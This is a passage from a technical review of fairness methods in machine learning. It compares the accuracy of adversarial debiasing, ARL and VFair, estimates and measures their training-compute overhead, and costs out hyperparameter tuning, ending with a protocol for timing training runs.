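The paper summarises this as a 53 to 67 percent cut in bias amplification with a loss of 1.2 to 2.2 points of accuracy. The loss is actually measured in F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

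Wang, Zhao and colleagues also compared the adversary with adding random noise to the ordinary network's internal representation, since a less accurate model tends to reveal less about gender anyway. Other studies would benefit from including this baseline. For the same reduction in bias amplification, the adversary lowered F1 less than noise did. It also did better than covering each person in the images with a black box, which left slightly more amplification on COCO (5.3 points) and lowered F1 to 41.8. Balancing the training data so that each object appeared about equally often with women and men didn't reduce amplification.

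The study is less convincing about how much the adversary lowers F1 relative to the best ERM model. The researchers describe fixed learning rates for the ordinary network and no search like the one Tan and colleagues ran. A better-tuned ERM model could have had a higher F1, which would make that drop larger.

### A re-test of ARL

ARL appears in neither NH-Fair nor FFB, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, compared it with ERM and with their own method, VFair. VFair also improves fairness without group labels, but it has no adversary. If every example has the same loss, then every possible group has the same average loss too. VFair therefore reduces the spread of the losses while trying to keep their average as low as ERM's:

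$$\min_\theta \; \sigma(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\theta) \le \delta$$

Here $\mu$ is the average loss, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the losses and $\delta$ is the highest average loss allowed. The second condition matters because a model that gives everyone a score of one half also has equal losses.

In practice, each training step follows the gradient $\lambda\nabla\mu + \nabla\sigma$, which amounts to giving example $i$ the weight

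$$w_i = \lambda + \frac{\ell_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(1 - \frac{\nabla\mu\cdot\nabla\sigma}{\lVert\nabla\mu\rVert^2},\; \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first expression for $\lambda$ contains a projection like the one in Zhang and colleagues' update rule. This projection removes the part of the fairness gradient that lies along the task gradient and leaves a full ERM step. The second expression keeps the weights from becoming negative.

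The batch of four from the section on ARL has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.3, with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.95. If $\lambda$ is 1, VFair gives the first three examples a weight of 0.42 each and the last a weight of 2.73, which is 68 percent of the total, compared with 47.5 percent in the ARL example. VFair can concentrate even more weight on a high-loss example, so wrong labels can harm its training too.

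The researchers trained each method ten times. Each cell gives the results for ERM, ARL and VFair. The worst group is the combination of protected attributes with the worst result.

| Dataset | Measure | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 84.67 / 84.60 / 84.74 | 80.20 / 80.11 / 80.36 |
| Adult | F1 | 75.02 / 74.90 / 75.98 | 72.17 / 71.85 / 72.74 |
| Law School | Accuracy | 85.59 / 85.27 / 85.40 | 74.49 / 74.78 / 75.25 |
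| COMPAS | Accuracy | 66.70 / 66.65 / 66.80 | 63.20 / 63.27 / 63.86 |
| CelebA | Accuracy | 92.80 / 93.26 / 93.43 | 89.77 / 89.84 / 91.09 |
| CelebA | F1 | 91.40 / 91.60 / 91.91 | 70.17 / 70.39 / 75.70 |

ARL is within half a point of ERM on every overall measure and even closer on worst-group results. On the three tabular datasets, none of VFair's accuracy results differed significantly from ERM's. VFair was more successful at regression than at classification. Wang, Li and colleagues explain that accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, so evening out the losses often leaves accuracy unchanged.

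### Why ARL's gains did not reappear

Lahoti and colleagues had reported that ARL raised AUC by about one point on Adult and Law School, and by slightly more for the worst group on Adult. Several differences between the studies could explain why the re-test found no such gain.

The re-test's accuracy and F1 figures don't contradict the original AUC results, because a method could raise AUC by ranking examples better without changing many of its decisions.

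This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In the original experiments on Adult, high earners had weights near 4 and most low earners had weights near 1. Weights of exactly 4 and 1 would multiply the model's predicted odds of a high income by four. At a threshold of one half, the model would then predict a high income for anyone whose real chance was above 20 percent, and accuracy would drop noticeably. The effect should be smaller in ARL because misclassified low earners also have high weights. Even so, ARL's accuracy and F1 on Adult were surprisingly close to ERM's, both within about 0.1 points. Wang, Li and colleagues also sorted each model's training losses and found that ARL's curve was close to ERM's. The adversary in the re-test may have had little effect.

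Two features of the re-test could have caused this. Its adversary had a hidden layer with 32 units, whereas the original adversary was linear. Wang, Li and colleagues also evaluated each method at the point in training where its loss was closest to that of a finished ERM model. This is a reasonable way to look for fairness without harm, but it favors versions of ARL that resemble ERM.

Tuning in the original study is another likely cause, since ARL's larger training steps, described earlier, may have given it an advantage over ERM. In FFB, plain ERM reached an average AUC of 0.911 on Adult over ten runs, compared with the 0.898 for ERM and 0.907 for ARL that Lahoti and colleagues reported. A well-trained ordinary model may therefore do as well as ARL did. The comparison is rough because the studies prepared the data differently. On COMPAS, FFB's ERM models did worse, with AUCs of 0.726 and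 0.730, than the 0.748 that Lahoti and colleagues reported for ERM.

Chance is the least likely explanation for ARL's AUC gain on Adult, which was three times the standard deviation of ERM's AUC in FFB (0.003 across runs with different data splits). Chance matters more for the re-test's results on small groups. On Law School, the worst group's accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points for both methods, so the re-test could have missed a real improvement of one point. For overall accuracy on Adult, the re-test was precise enough to rule out a gain of much more than half a point.

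Weak tuning of the original ERM baseline is the most plausible single cause, but only a new experiment could confirm it. That experiment would use the linear adversary, report AUC as well as accuracy, and give ERM as many trials as ARL, with a range of learning rates wide enough to allow for ARL's larger steps. It should also include weights that depend only on the label, which the original study left out. Until someone runs it, a team should not expect ARL to improve accuracy, and should check on its own data whether ARL gives a one-point gain in AUC.

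## Counting the extra computation in each training step

Training against an adversary can increase computing time as well as reduce accuracy. A team can estimate the extra computation in advance by counting the forward and backward passes through the predictor in each training step. This estimate is in arithmetic operations; the next section covers measured times.

### What an ordinary step costs

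Let $P$ be the number of operations in one forward pass of a batch through the predictor, and $A$ the number for the adversary. In a forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. In a backward pass, each layer does two multiplications of the same size, one to compute the gradients for its own weights and one to compute the gradients it passes to the layer below. A backward pass therefore takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass.

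Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI computing, derived this rule and checked it with a profiler, a tool that counts the operations a program performs. The measured ratios for deep image networks were close to two, and Epoch AI attributes most of the remaining differences to profiler errors.

An ERM step has one forward pass and one backward pass, so it costs $P + 2P = 3P$. Suppose another method runs the predictor forwards $F$ times and backwards $B$ times for each update of the predictor. If the adversary is small enough to ignore, the method's cost relative to ERM is

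$$\text{ratio per step} \approx \frac{F + 2B}{3}$$

The lowest layer of a network takes less computation than the rule suggests, because there is no layer below it and its backward pass therefore needs only one multiplication. In a shallow network, most of the weights can be in that layer, and the backward pass may then take little more computation than the forward pass. If a backward pass takes $b$ times as much computation as a forward pass, the ratio is $(F + bB)/(1 + b)$.

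### Passes per step for each method

| Training step | $F$ | $B$ | Operations | Ratio to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | $3P$ | 1 |
| Debiasing with gradient reversal | 1 | 1 | $3P + 3A$ | about 1 |
| Debiasing with the projected update | 1 | 2 | $5P + 3A$ | about 1.67 |
| ARL, shared forward pass | 1 | 1 | $3P + 3A$ | about 1 |
| ARL, separate steps | 2 | 1 | $4P + 4A$ | about 1.33 |
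| ARL, separate steps with unused gradients | 2 | 2 | $6P + 6A$ | about 2 |
| $k$ adversary steps on fresh batches, then one joint backward pass | $1 + k$ | 1 | $(3 + k)P + (3 + 3k)A$ | about $(3 + k)/3$ |

Gradient reversal adds almost no computation because the two losses share one backward pass. The projected update of Zhang and colleagues needs a separate gradient for each loss. Both gradients use the same forward pass, but the second backward pass adds $2P$.

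A custom program could avoid some of this computation when the adversary receives only the score. Each person's score is a single number, so both gradients use the same derivatives inside the network, scaled differently for each person. Computing those derivatives once would reduce the total from $5P$ to $4P$, provided that no layer mixes information from different people in the batch.

VFair, the method that Wang and colleagues compared with ARL, has no adversary, but by this count it takes as much computation as the projected update. Its formula for $\lambda$ needs the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the losses' standard deviation separately, so it also requires two backward passes.

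How much computation ARL adds depends on how the programmer writes the adversary's step. That step uses each example's loss but not the loss's gradient with respect to the predictor's weights. The most efficient version computes the losses once and uses them for both updates. The version with separate steps updates the predictor first, then runs it forward again so that the adversary's update uses the new losses.

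It is easy to accidentally write the version that needs the most computation. The weighted loss depends on both models, and by default a library such as PyTorch computes gradients for every parameter that affects the loss. Unless the programmer tells the library to treat the predictor's output as a constant during the adversary's step, that step includes a full backward pass through the predictor, which the program discards. Treating the output as a constant lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.33 without changing the trained model.

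Lahoti and colleagues write that the two models train alternately, which suggests separate steps. But their diagram shows both models in a single graph, which would also allow a shared forward pass. With a shared pass, the adversary trains on losses that are one predictor update out of date. This should matter little when the updates are small.

Extra adversary steps take more computation than the adversary's size suggests, because each fresh batch must first go through the predictor to produce the scores the adversary needs. This adds $P$ per step. One such step gives a ratio of 1.33 and five give 2.67. In PikaLab's *Adversarial Debiasing*, the user can choose the number of steps. The software of Belle II, a particle-physics experiment that uses the same kind of training, defaults to 13 rounds of adversary training for each round of the main network, which would give a ratio of 5.3 with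 fresh batches throughout. Combining $k$ such steps with the projected update gives a ratio of $(5 + k)/3$.

An adversary that takes several steps on the same batch needs much less computation. The predictor doesn't change between those steps, so the program can store its scores and reuse them, and each extra step adds only $3A$. However, the adversary then learns from fewer people and may fit the peculiarities of that batch.

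### How large the adversary is

In the ARL experiments, the predictor has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the adversary is linear. Suppose there are 100 input features, close to the 101 columns that Han and colleagues get from Adult after turning its categories into numbers. The parameters, including one constant per unit, are then:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, first hidden layer | $100 \times 64 + 64$ | 6,464 |
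| Predictor, second hidden layer | $64 \times 32 + 32$ | 2,080 |
| Predictor, output | $32 + 1$ | 33 |
| Predictor, total | | 8,577 |
| Adversary (100 features and the label) | $101 + 1$ | 102 |

The adversary is 1.2 percent of the predictor's size, so running it forwards and backwards once per step would raise the operation count by about 1 percent. If ARL takes a third more computation than ERM, or twice as much, nearly all of the increase comes from repeated passes through the predictor.

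The lowest-layer correction matters for this predictor because the network is shallow. Its first layer holds 6,400 of the 8,480 weights (excluding the constants), so a backward pass takes only 1.25 times as much computation as a forward pass. The ratio for ARL with separate steps rises from 1.33 to 1.45, because the additional forward pass is now a larger share of an ERM step. If the same network used the projected update, the ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.55.

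The computation added by a larger adversary is not negligible. The adversary that Wang and colleagues used when they re-tested ARL had a hidden layer of 32 units. With 100 features, it would have 3,297 parameters, 38 percent as many as the predictor above, and would add about a third to the computation in each step even with a shared forward pass. If the adversary is as large as the predictor, gradient reversal takes twice as much computation as ERM. Adversaries that take a hidden layer as input are more likely to reach that size than those that take the score, because they have many more inputs.

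### Checking the count against public code

AIF360, an open-source Python toolkit for reducing bias, includes the projected update. Its training loop matches the count:

- One call per batch computes both losses and applies both updates, so the predictor runs forwards once.
- The code computes the gradient of the adversary's loss and the gradient of the prediction loss separately, both for the predictor's weights. That makes two backward passes through the predictor.
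- A further gradient computation updates the adversary. The code restricts it to the adversary's own parameters, so it never goes back through the predictor.

The adversary has five parameters. The predictor has 101 input columns and one hidden layer of 200 units, for a total of 20,601 parameters. Almost all of its weights are in the first layer, so a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and the ratio is about 1.5 instead of 1.67.

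AIF360 calculates the projection separately for each block of weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat all the weights as one long vector in their published formula. This difference can change the direction of the update but hardly affects the amount of computation. The toolkit also has an option to turn debiasing off and train the same predictor for the same number of passes through the data, which lets a team compare the training times of ERM and the projected update.

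Fairlearn uses the same update rule, so it also needs both gradients. In its simplest example, the predictor has 50 hidden units and the adversary has three. With 101 input columns, the predictor has 5,151 parameters and the adversary has 10. AllenNLP applies the rule to pretrained language models, which are usually deep enough for the ratio to be close to 1.67.

The public code from Critical Data is an example of the case that needs little extra computation. It adds the task loss to the adversary's loss, runs one backward pass on the sum and takes one optimiser step. Apart from the adversary's own operations, this is the same computation as an ERM step.

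A reader can place an unfamiliar program in the table by finding $F$ and $B$. $F$ is the number of calls to the predictor between two consecutive updates of its weights. $B$ is the number of gradient computations that reach those weights in the same interval, including any whose results the program discards.

### What the operation count leaves out

The optimiser updates every weight once per step, whatever the batch size. Epoch AI counts 2 operations per weight for stochastic gradient descent and about 18 for Adam. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight for each example. With Fairlearn's default settings, Adam and a batch of 32, the update takes 18/64, or 28 percent, as many operations as a forward pass. With a batch of 512, it takes less than 2 percent. The projection adds roughly another nine operations per weight. For a predictor with one hidden layer, the effects of the update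 and the projection on the ratio nearly cancel, so it stays at about 1.5.

Each instruction a program sends to a processor takes time to start, however little arithmetic it involves. A forward pass of 32 examples through ARL's predictor needs about 540,000 arithmetic operations. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion operations a second would finish them in about 0.05 microseconds, but it typically takes several microseconds to start a single matrix multiplication. For models this small, time depends more on the number of separate instructions than on the amount of arithmetic.

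By that measure, even a tiny adversary can add a lot to each training step. In AIF360, the predictor takes about six instructions to compute its score, and the five-parameter adversary takes about ten to compute its guess. If every instruction took equally long, $A$ would be about $1.7P$, and the projected update would take $5P + 3(1.7P) \approx 10P$, or 3.3 times as much as ERM. Larger batches reduce this effect because each instruction then does more computation.

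Programs rarely run a processor at full speed. Epoch AI estimated that most of the networks it tested used between 30 and 75 percent of the hardware's capacity. Two programs with the same operation count could therefore differ in running time by a factor of 2.5, so ratios of operation counts predict relative running times well only when both methods use a similar share of the hardware's capacity.

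**Data loading.** Reading and preparing a batch takes the same time for every method that uses one batch per step, which moves the ratio closer to 1. Suppose loading takes as long as the computation in an ERM step and the two don't overlap. The ratio for the projected update then falls from 1.67 to 1.33. Adversary steps on fresh batches raise the ratio because each requires loading another batch. With five such steps, the ratio rises from 2.67 to 4.33.

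The projected update needs more memory than an ordinary update. Both of its backward passes use the hidden-layer values from the forward pass, so it has to keep those values until the second backward pass is over. It also stores two gradients at once. At four bytes per number, the second gradient takes 34 kilobytes for ARL's predictor and 4 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. If a model barely fits in memory, the team may have to use smaller batches, which means more steps per pass through the data.

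### Steps to convergence

The ratios so far compare single steps. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* calculates the total by multiplying the operations per example, forwards and backwards, by the number of examples processed. At equal batch sizes, the overhead of a whole training run is therefore a product:

$$\text{total ratio} = \text{ratio per step} \times \frac{\text{steps the method needs}}{\text{steps ERM needs}}$$

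The second factor can easily be the larger one, because AllenNLP and Fairlearn both recommend low learning rates for adversarial training. Under plain gradient descent, halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to move the same distance. Gradient reversal would then need twice as much total computation as ERM, even though each step needs about the same amount. The projected update would need 3.3 times as much as ERM.

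ARL could finish training in fewer steps than ERM at the same nominal learning rate because its steps are larger, as described earlier. Doubling ERM's learning rate would also make its steps larger, so this is not a real reduction in computation.

No general formula gives the number of training steps. ERM can stop when its validation loss stops falling, but with an adversary, the prediction loss and the fairness gap can move in opposite directions, and the gap can widen again after narrowing. A fair comparison therefore needs a stopping rule chosen in advance, like the one in Fairlearn's example. A run that never meets the rule, as happened there, uses all the steps allowed.

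Checking the rule also takes computation. The code in Fairlearn's example evaluates the model on about 9,800 people after every 50 training steps of 128 people each. Over those 50 steps, the projected update takes as much computation as about 19,000 single-person forward passes through this shallow predictor, so the checks add roughly 50 percent. Checking every 500 steps would add about 5 percent but might miss a good checkpoint.

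Pretraining also changes the total. Suppose a team trains a predictor by ERM and then debiases it with the projected update for half as many steps. The two stages together take $1 + 0.5 \times 1.67 = 1.83$ times as much computation as ERM alone. If the team already has the ERM model, debiasing it takes only 0.83 times as much computation as ERM.

### Prediction after training

The finished classifier takes the same amount of computation to run as an ERM classifier of the same size, one forward pass per person, because the team discards the adversary after training. ARL's adversary couldn't run on new people anyway, since it needs the true label as an input.

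AIF360's prediction function confirms this. It passes the true labels and the protected attribute to TensorFlow along with the features, but the score doesn't depend on either of them, so TensorFlow runs only the predictor.

The extra computation is therefore needed only once, during training, and a team can weigh it against how much it will use the model. AIF360's predictor makes 50 passes through the data by default, so training it on 30,000 people processes 1.5 million examples. The projected update adds one backward pass per example, which in this shallow network takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The added computation is thus about the same as scoring 1.5 million people with the finished classifier.

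## Measured training times and the cost of tuning

Operation counts only roughly predict how long adversarial training takes, so a team also needs measured times. The usual measure is the overhead ratio, which is a method's training time divided by the training time of ERM on the same model, data and hardware. Published times for ARL, LAFTR and an adversarial method for graph data give ratios from 0.96 to 1.83.

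### ARL on the Law School data

Wang and colleagues, who developed VFair and re-tested ARL, timed four methods on the Law School dataset with one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. All four used a predictor with an embedding layer and hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and ARL also used its 32-unit adversary.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Ratio to ERM |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 349.4 | 1 |
| DRO | 243.5 | 0.70 |
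| ARL | 640.1 | 1.83 |
| VFair | 677.6 | 1.94 |

ARL took 1.83 times as long as ERM, a difference of just under five minutes. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra time to ARL's inner and outer loops. They identify the backward pass as the bottleneck, and VFair needs two backward passes per step. Operation counts put ARL's ratio between 1 and 2, depending on how its step is programmed, and the measured ratio falls within that range. We can't tell from the ratio how the researchers programmed the step, because the training time for such a small network depends on the number of instructions as well as the amount of arithmetic.

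DRO's training time is a reason to be cautious about the whole table. A DRO step computes the same losses as an ERM step and then applies a threshold to them, so it should take at least as long, but DRO finished in 70 percent of ERM's time. Either DRO took fewer steps or the machine's speed varied a lot between runs. The table gives only one time per method, without step counts or the variation between runs, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. If DRO's 243.5 seconds better reflects ordinary training time on that machine, the ratio of ARL's time to ordinary training time rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

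DRO's model was also much less accurate on Law School, averaging 59.8 percent compared with 85.6 percent for ERM, so the time it saved had no practical value.

The researchers matched each method's final model to a finished ERM model, so anyone who follows their procedure has to train the ERM model first. Together, the ERM and ARL runs take 989.5 seconds, or 2.8 times as long as ERM alone. A team that wants a fair comparison needs the ERM model anyway, so it may not count that model's training time as extra.

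VFair could probably run faster by using only the second of the two expressions for $\lambda$ in its formula, $\mu/\sigma$. Only the first requires separate gradients, so this version needs one backward pass per step and should take about as long as ERM. Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy when testing which components matter. On Adult, Law School and CelebA, its overall accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full method's, and its worst-group accuracy was up to 0.5 points lower. On COMPAS, its overall accuracy was 64.3 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for the full method.

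### LAFTR on four image datasets

Tan and colleagues timed ERM, LAFTR and ten other methods on a cluster with Nvidia A100 graphics cards, using the 18-layer ResNet from their main comparison. The times include training, validation and testing, and are averages of five runs. The table also includes MCDP, which uses a penalty instead of an adversary.

| Dataset | Images | ERM (seconds) | LAFTR (seconds) | MCDP (seconds) | LAFTR's ratio to ERM |
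|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | 113.1 | 175.8 | 112.9 | 1.55 |
| FairFace | 100,000 | 54.5 | 83.8 | 55.6 | 1.54 |
| Facet | 30,000 | 26.4 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 1.50 |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.0 | 1.03 |

These times are for one "round", which Tan and colleagues don't define but which is almost certainly one pass through the data. One pass through CelebA's 200,000 images in 113 seconds is about 1,800 images per second, a plausible speed for this network. A full training run of up to 100 passes could not finish in that time.

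LAFTR added 65,921 parameters, which is exactly how many an adversary with 128 hidden units would have if it took the ResNet's 512 features and the true label as input. The ResNet has about 11 million parameters, so the adversary is only 0.6 percent of its size, and the adversary's computation can't explain a 50 percent increase in training time. Most of the increase must come from repeated passes through the ResNet.

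A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 80 percent of the images are used for training and the rest for validation and testing, which need only a forward pass. One additional forward pass per training step would then raise the time for a round by 31 percent, and one additional backward pass by 62 percent. The measured increase on three of the datasets, 50 to 55 percent, is between these two figures.

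UTKFace is the exception, probably because of slow data loading. ERM needed 1.7 seconds per thousand images on UTKFace but less than 0.6 on CelebA, although the network was the same and the researchers resized all images to the same dimensions. The graphics card was probably idle much of the time on UTKFace while images loaded. LAFTR could do most of its extra computation during those idle periods, so it added only 1.2 seconds. A team that runs this test with slow data loading might conclude that the adversary adds no training time, then find that it increases training time by half on a faster system.

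MCDP's training time was within 2 percent of ERM's on all four datasets. A penalty of this kind uses scores the predictor has already computed, so it adds little beyond some arithmetic on each batch. RandAugment took 2 percent longer than ERM on average. Tan and colleagues conclude that LAFTR did not get better results than simpler methods despite its additional computation.

The ratios for LAFTR compare single passes, so they don't account for how many passes each method needs. The benchmark allowed up to 100 passes and stopped a run after 10 passes without improvement on the validation data. If ERM stopped after 30 passes and LAFTR after 40, LAFTR's ratio on CelebA would rise from 1.55 to 2.07. If LAFTR stopped after 20 instead, the ratio would fall to 1.04.

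### An adversary for graph data

FairGNN applies adversarial debiasing to graphs, such as a social network in which each node is a person and each edge is a friendship. A graph neural network predicts a label for each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. FairGNN adds an adversary that predicts the protected attribute from the resulting node representations, and another network that estimates the attribute for people for whom it is unknown.

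Liu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing*, timed FairGNN and a plain graph network on an Nvidia RTX 4090. Both networks had two graph layers with 128 hidden units and trained for up to 200 passes with early stopping. The last two columns below give the plain network's result followed by FairGNN's, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Nodes | Plain network (seconds) | FairGNN (seconds) | Ratio | Accuracy | Parity gap |
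|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 1,787 | 1,874 | 1.05 | 69.3 → 64.6 | 5.1 → 3.4 |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 1,660 | 1,600 | 0.96 | 70.8 → 64.6 | 8.4 → 6.8 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 970 | 980 | 1.01 | 73.5 → 70.5 | 12.3 → 6.9 |
| Bail | 18,876 | 559 | 563 | 1.01 | 84.3 → 84.7 | 9.0 → 7.1 |
| German | 1,000 | 13 | 17 | 1.31 | 71.4 → 69.2 | 37.9 → 3.8 |
| NBA | 403 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 72.8 → 70.5 | 3.0 → 2.8 |

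On two datasets of users from different regions of Pokec, a Slovak social network, FairGNN took about as long to train as the plain neural network but lost five to six points of accuracy. On German, a credit dataset, it took four seconds longer to train and removed nine tenths of the parity gap.

Liu and colleagues write in their analysis that the adversary effectively doubles the computation needed for backpropagation. If so, and if forward and backward passes took up all the training time, the ratio would be about 1.67. All the measured ratios are lower, and on the four larger graphs they are close to 1.

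The plain network's time on Pokec-z suggests why. Training took 1,787 seconds for at most 200 passes, or at least 8.9 seconds per pass on average. One pass through a two-layer network of this size needs roughly ten billion arithmetic operations, which an RTX 4090 can do in a small fraction of a second. Almost all the time must therefore go to other work, such as preparing the graph or moving data to the card, so an adversary could double the arithmetic without noticeably changing the total time.

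The ratios for the two smallest datasets are imprecise. If the reported times are rounded to the nearest second, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6 on NBA and from 1.2 to 1.4 on German. Setting up a second network also takes some time however small the dataset is, which adds proportionally more to a 13-second run than to a half-hour one.

FairGNN's time on Pokec-n was 60 seconds faster, but early stopping may have ended its runs sooner, or the difference may be ordinary variation, since the times were published without a measure of spread. The result is therefore not evidence that an adversary speeds up training. Design choices unrelated to fairness had effects of a similar size. On Pokec-z, replacing the plain network with either of two other standard graph networks added about 54 seconds, compared with 87 seconds for FairGNN.

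### Why the ratios differ

Much of the variation comes from the share of training time that the adversary leaves unchanged. Let $s$ be that share of ERM's time, including data loading and evaluation, and let $r$ be the overhead ratio for the rest. If the two kinds of work don't overlap, the ratio for the whole run is

$$R = s + (1 - s)\,r$$

If $r = 1.67$, FairGNN's overhead ratio of 1.05 on Pokec-z means that about 93 percent of the time was unaffected by the adversary. A faster data loader reduces $s$, so it can raise an adversary's overhead ratio even though it shortens training both with and without the adversary.

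Differences in the number of passes can also distort a comparison. Liu and colleagues' own method, FairGHDC, replaces gradient descent with simple updates to long vectors. It took 180 seconds on Pokec-z, a tenth of the plain network's time. But they trained it for 20 passes and allowed the neural networks up to 200, so the difference in passes could account for the whole speed-up. The appendix with the running times describes FairGHDC as making a single pass, which would make the comparison even less equal. If FairGHDC needs fewer passes, that saves time, but it doesn't show that each pass is faster.

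Ethical Adversaries uses an adversary that guesses the protected attribute and an attack that generates new examples the current model gets wrong. It adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model and repeats. On the Adult data, ordinary training of a network with three hidden layers took 116 seconds on an Nvidia TITAN V, while a single iteration of Ethical Adversaries took 1,440 seconds, about 12 times as long. On COMPAS, an iteration took 7 times as long as ordinary training. The method ran for 50 iterations, so at that speed a full run on Adult would take 20 hours.

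Most of that time probably goes to generating examples and retraining on them, which ordinary adversarial debiasing doesn't do. The ratio of 12 is therefore a poor guide to how much longer training takes with an adversary added through gradient reversal or the projected update.

ARL's ratio of 1.83 is the highest among methods that only add an adversary, and it comes from the smallest predictor whose layer sizes are known in detail. This fits the earlier point that a small network's time depends heavily on the number of instructions. But a single run on one dataset is weak evidence, and the ratio could be quite different for a larger model. The image results are better evidence for deep networks because they come from five runs each and agree closely on three datasets.

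### What tuning adds

Nobody knows the right adversary settings in advance, so a team has to train several models. If it tries $K$ settings from $S$ random starts each, and every run takes $R$ times as long as ERM, the search takes as long as

$$K \times S \times R$$

The table applies this to ARL, using the measured ratio of 1.83 and 640.1 seconds per run on Law School. The five adversary settings might be learning rates or hidden-layer sizes.

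| Search | Runs | Cost in ERM runs | Time on Law School |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 1 | 1.8 | 11 minutes |
| Five adversary settings | 5 | 9.2 | 53 minutes |
| Five adversary settings, three random starts each | 15 | 27.5 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Five adversary settings with each of four predictor learning rates | 20 | 36.6 | 3 hours 33 minutes |

A search over five adversary settings thus takes about as long as nine ERM runs. A penalty such as MCDP also has a strength that the team must choose, and trying five values would take about as long as five ERM runs, because each run is as fast as ERM. The adversary's slower training accounts for the other four.

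Even the longest of these searches takes no more than an afternoon on small tables of data, but searches on images can take weeks. The benchmark by Tan and colleagues used about 9,600 hours (1.1 years) of time on a single graphics card to cover nearly 100 pairings of a method with a dataset. If almost all of that time went into the searches, tuning one method on one dataset took about 100 hours on average. Each search had 100 to 200 trials, so a single run took between half an hour and an hour.

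CelebA is the slowest of the four datasets they timed. On CelebA, 100 LAFTR runs of 100 passes each would take 488 hours, compared with 314 hours for ERM. The ratio is 1.55, the same as for a single pass, but the difference grows from about a minute to more than a week. Early stopping reduces both totals.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, timed whole tuning searches. None of the methods they timed uses adversarial debiasing or ARL, so the results apply to those two only by analogy, though they do apply to the general problem of reweighting examples without group labels. The timings come from about 40,000 images of handwritten digits, coloured so that a model can usually identify the digit from its colour without learning its shape.

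Their own method, TAB, has no settings to tune beyond those of ordinary training. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model and record every example's loss throughout training.
2. Within each class, sort the examples into two clusters with similar loss histories.
3. Duplicate randomly chosen examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

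The enlarged dataset can be up to twice the original size, so the two training runs together should take up to three times as long as ERM. In the test, TAB took at most about 2.5 times as long.

JTT ("Just Train Twice") trains an ordinary model for a few passes, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Like ARL, it directs training towards errors without knowing anyone's group. It adds two settings to tune, the number of passes for the first model and the extra weight. Searching over them took 14.8 times as long as TAB's slowest run, or about as long as 37 ERM runs. The search time depends on how many combinations are tried, so a team could shorten it by trying fewer, at the risk of missing the best one.

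A long search doesn't guarantee good settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected each method's settings by overall accuracy on validation data, as a team without group labels would have to. On Waterbirds, the JTT model they selected classified 44.5 percent of the worst group correctly, slightly less than ERM's 44.9 percent. The JTT settings they tried averaged 49.6 percent, so picking one at random would have given a better result on average than the search did. The best setting reached about 60 percent.

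The selection failed because the validation images contained the same misleading backgrounds as the training images. A model that relies on the background classifies most of them correctly, so its overall accuracy is high. ARL can have the same problem when a team tunes it for overall AUC, as Lahoti and colleagues did. A modest validation set with group labels could make the same number of training runs much more useful.

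Early stopping can cause a related problem. In a test on Waterbirds, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that overall validation accuracy fell as the model stopped relying on the background, then rose again. Accuracy on birds with unusual backgrounds kept improving throughout. Stopping training when overall accuracy falls would save time but keep a model that does worse on those birds.

### Making the search cheaper

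Tuning in stages reduces the number of runs. A team can first choose the predictor's learning rate with four ERM runs, then keep that rate and try five adversary settings. At ARL's ratio, this takes as long as 4 + 9.2 = 13.2 ERM runs instead of 36.6. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used this shortcut, carrying over the learning rate and weight decay from ERM to the other methods.

The shortcut assumes that a good learning rate for ERM is also good for the fairness method. That is doubtful for ARL, whose weights make each step larger, and for adversarial debiasing, which often needs lower rates. Trying one higher and one lower rate with the best adversary setting would add 3.7 ERM runs and bring the total to 16.8, still less than half the number needed to try every combination.

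Repeated runs are most useful near the end of the search. The team can try every setting from one random start, then train the best two from several more. With five settings and four extra starts for each of the best two, this takes 13 runs, compared with 25 if every setting gets five starts. The team may drop a good setting because of an unlucky first run, which is more likely with methods whose results vary widely, such as LAFTR on Facet.

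### A protocol for timing one's own runs

Published ratios can't replace a measurement on a team's own model and data. A useful measurement needs one short test of the training step and several complete runs.

1. Use the same machine, predictor, batch size, numerical precision and data loader for both methods. Make sure that no other program is using the graphics card.

2. Write down what the clock covers. Record data preparation, training steps, validation and testing separately, because only the training steps should differ much between the methods.

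3. Time the training step on its own. Run about 50 steps first and discard their times, since a program often spends its first steps reserving memory and setting up. Then time several hundred. A graphics card works through its instructions in the background, so the program must wait for the card to finish before it reads the clock. Otherwise it may record only the time taken to send the instructions.

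4. Repeat the step test with a batch that is already in the card's memory. If the overhead ratio is much higher than with normal data loading, the loader is hiding some of the adversary's cost, as probably happened on UTKFace.

5. Fix the stopping rule before the complete runs, and record how many steps each run takes to meet it. Report any run that never does.

6. Do at least five complete runs of each method, alternating between ERM and the fairness method. If the team does all the ERM runs first, a change in the machine's temperature or workload can look like a difference between the methods.

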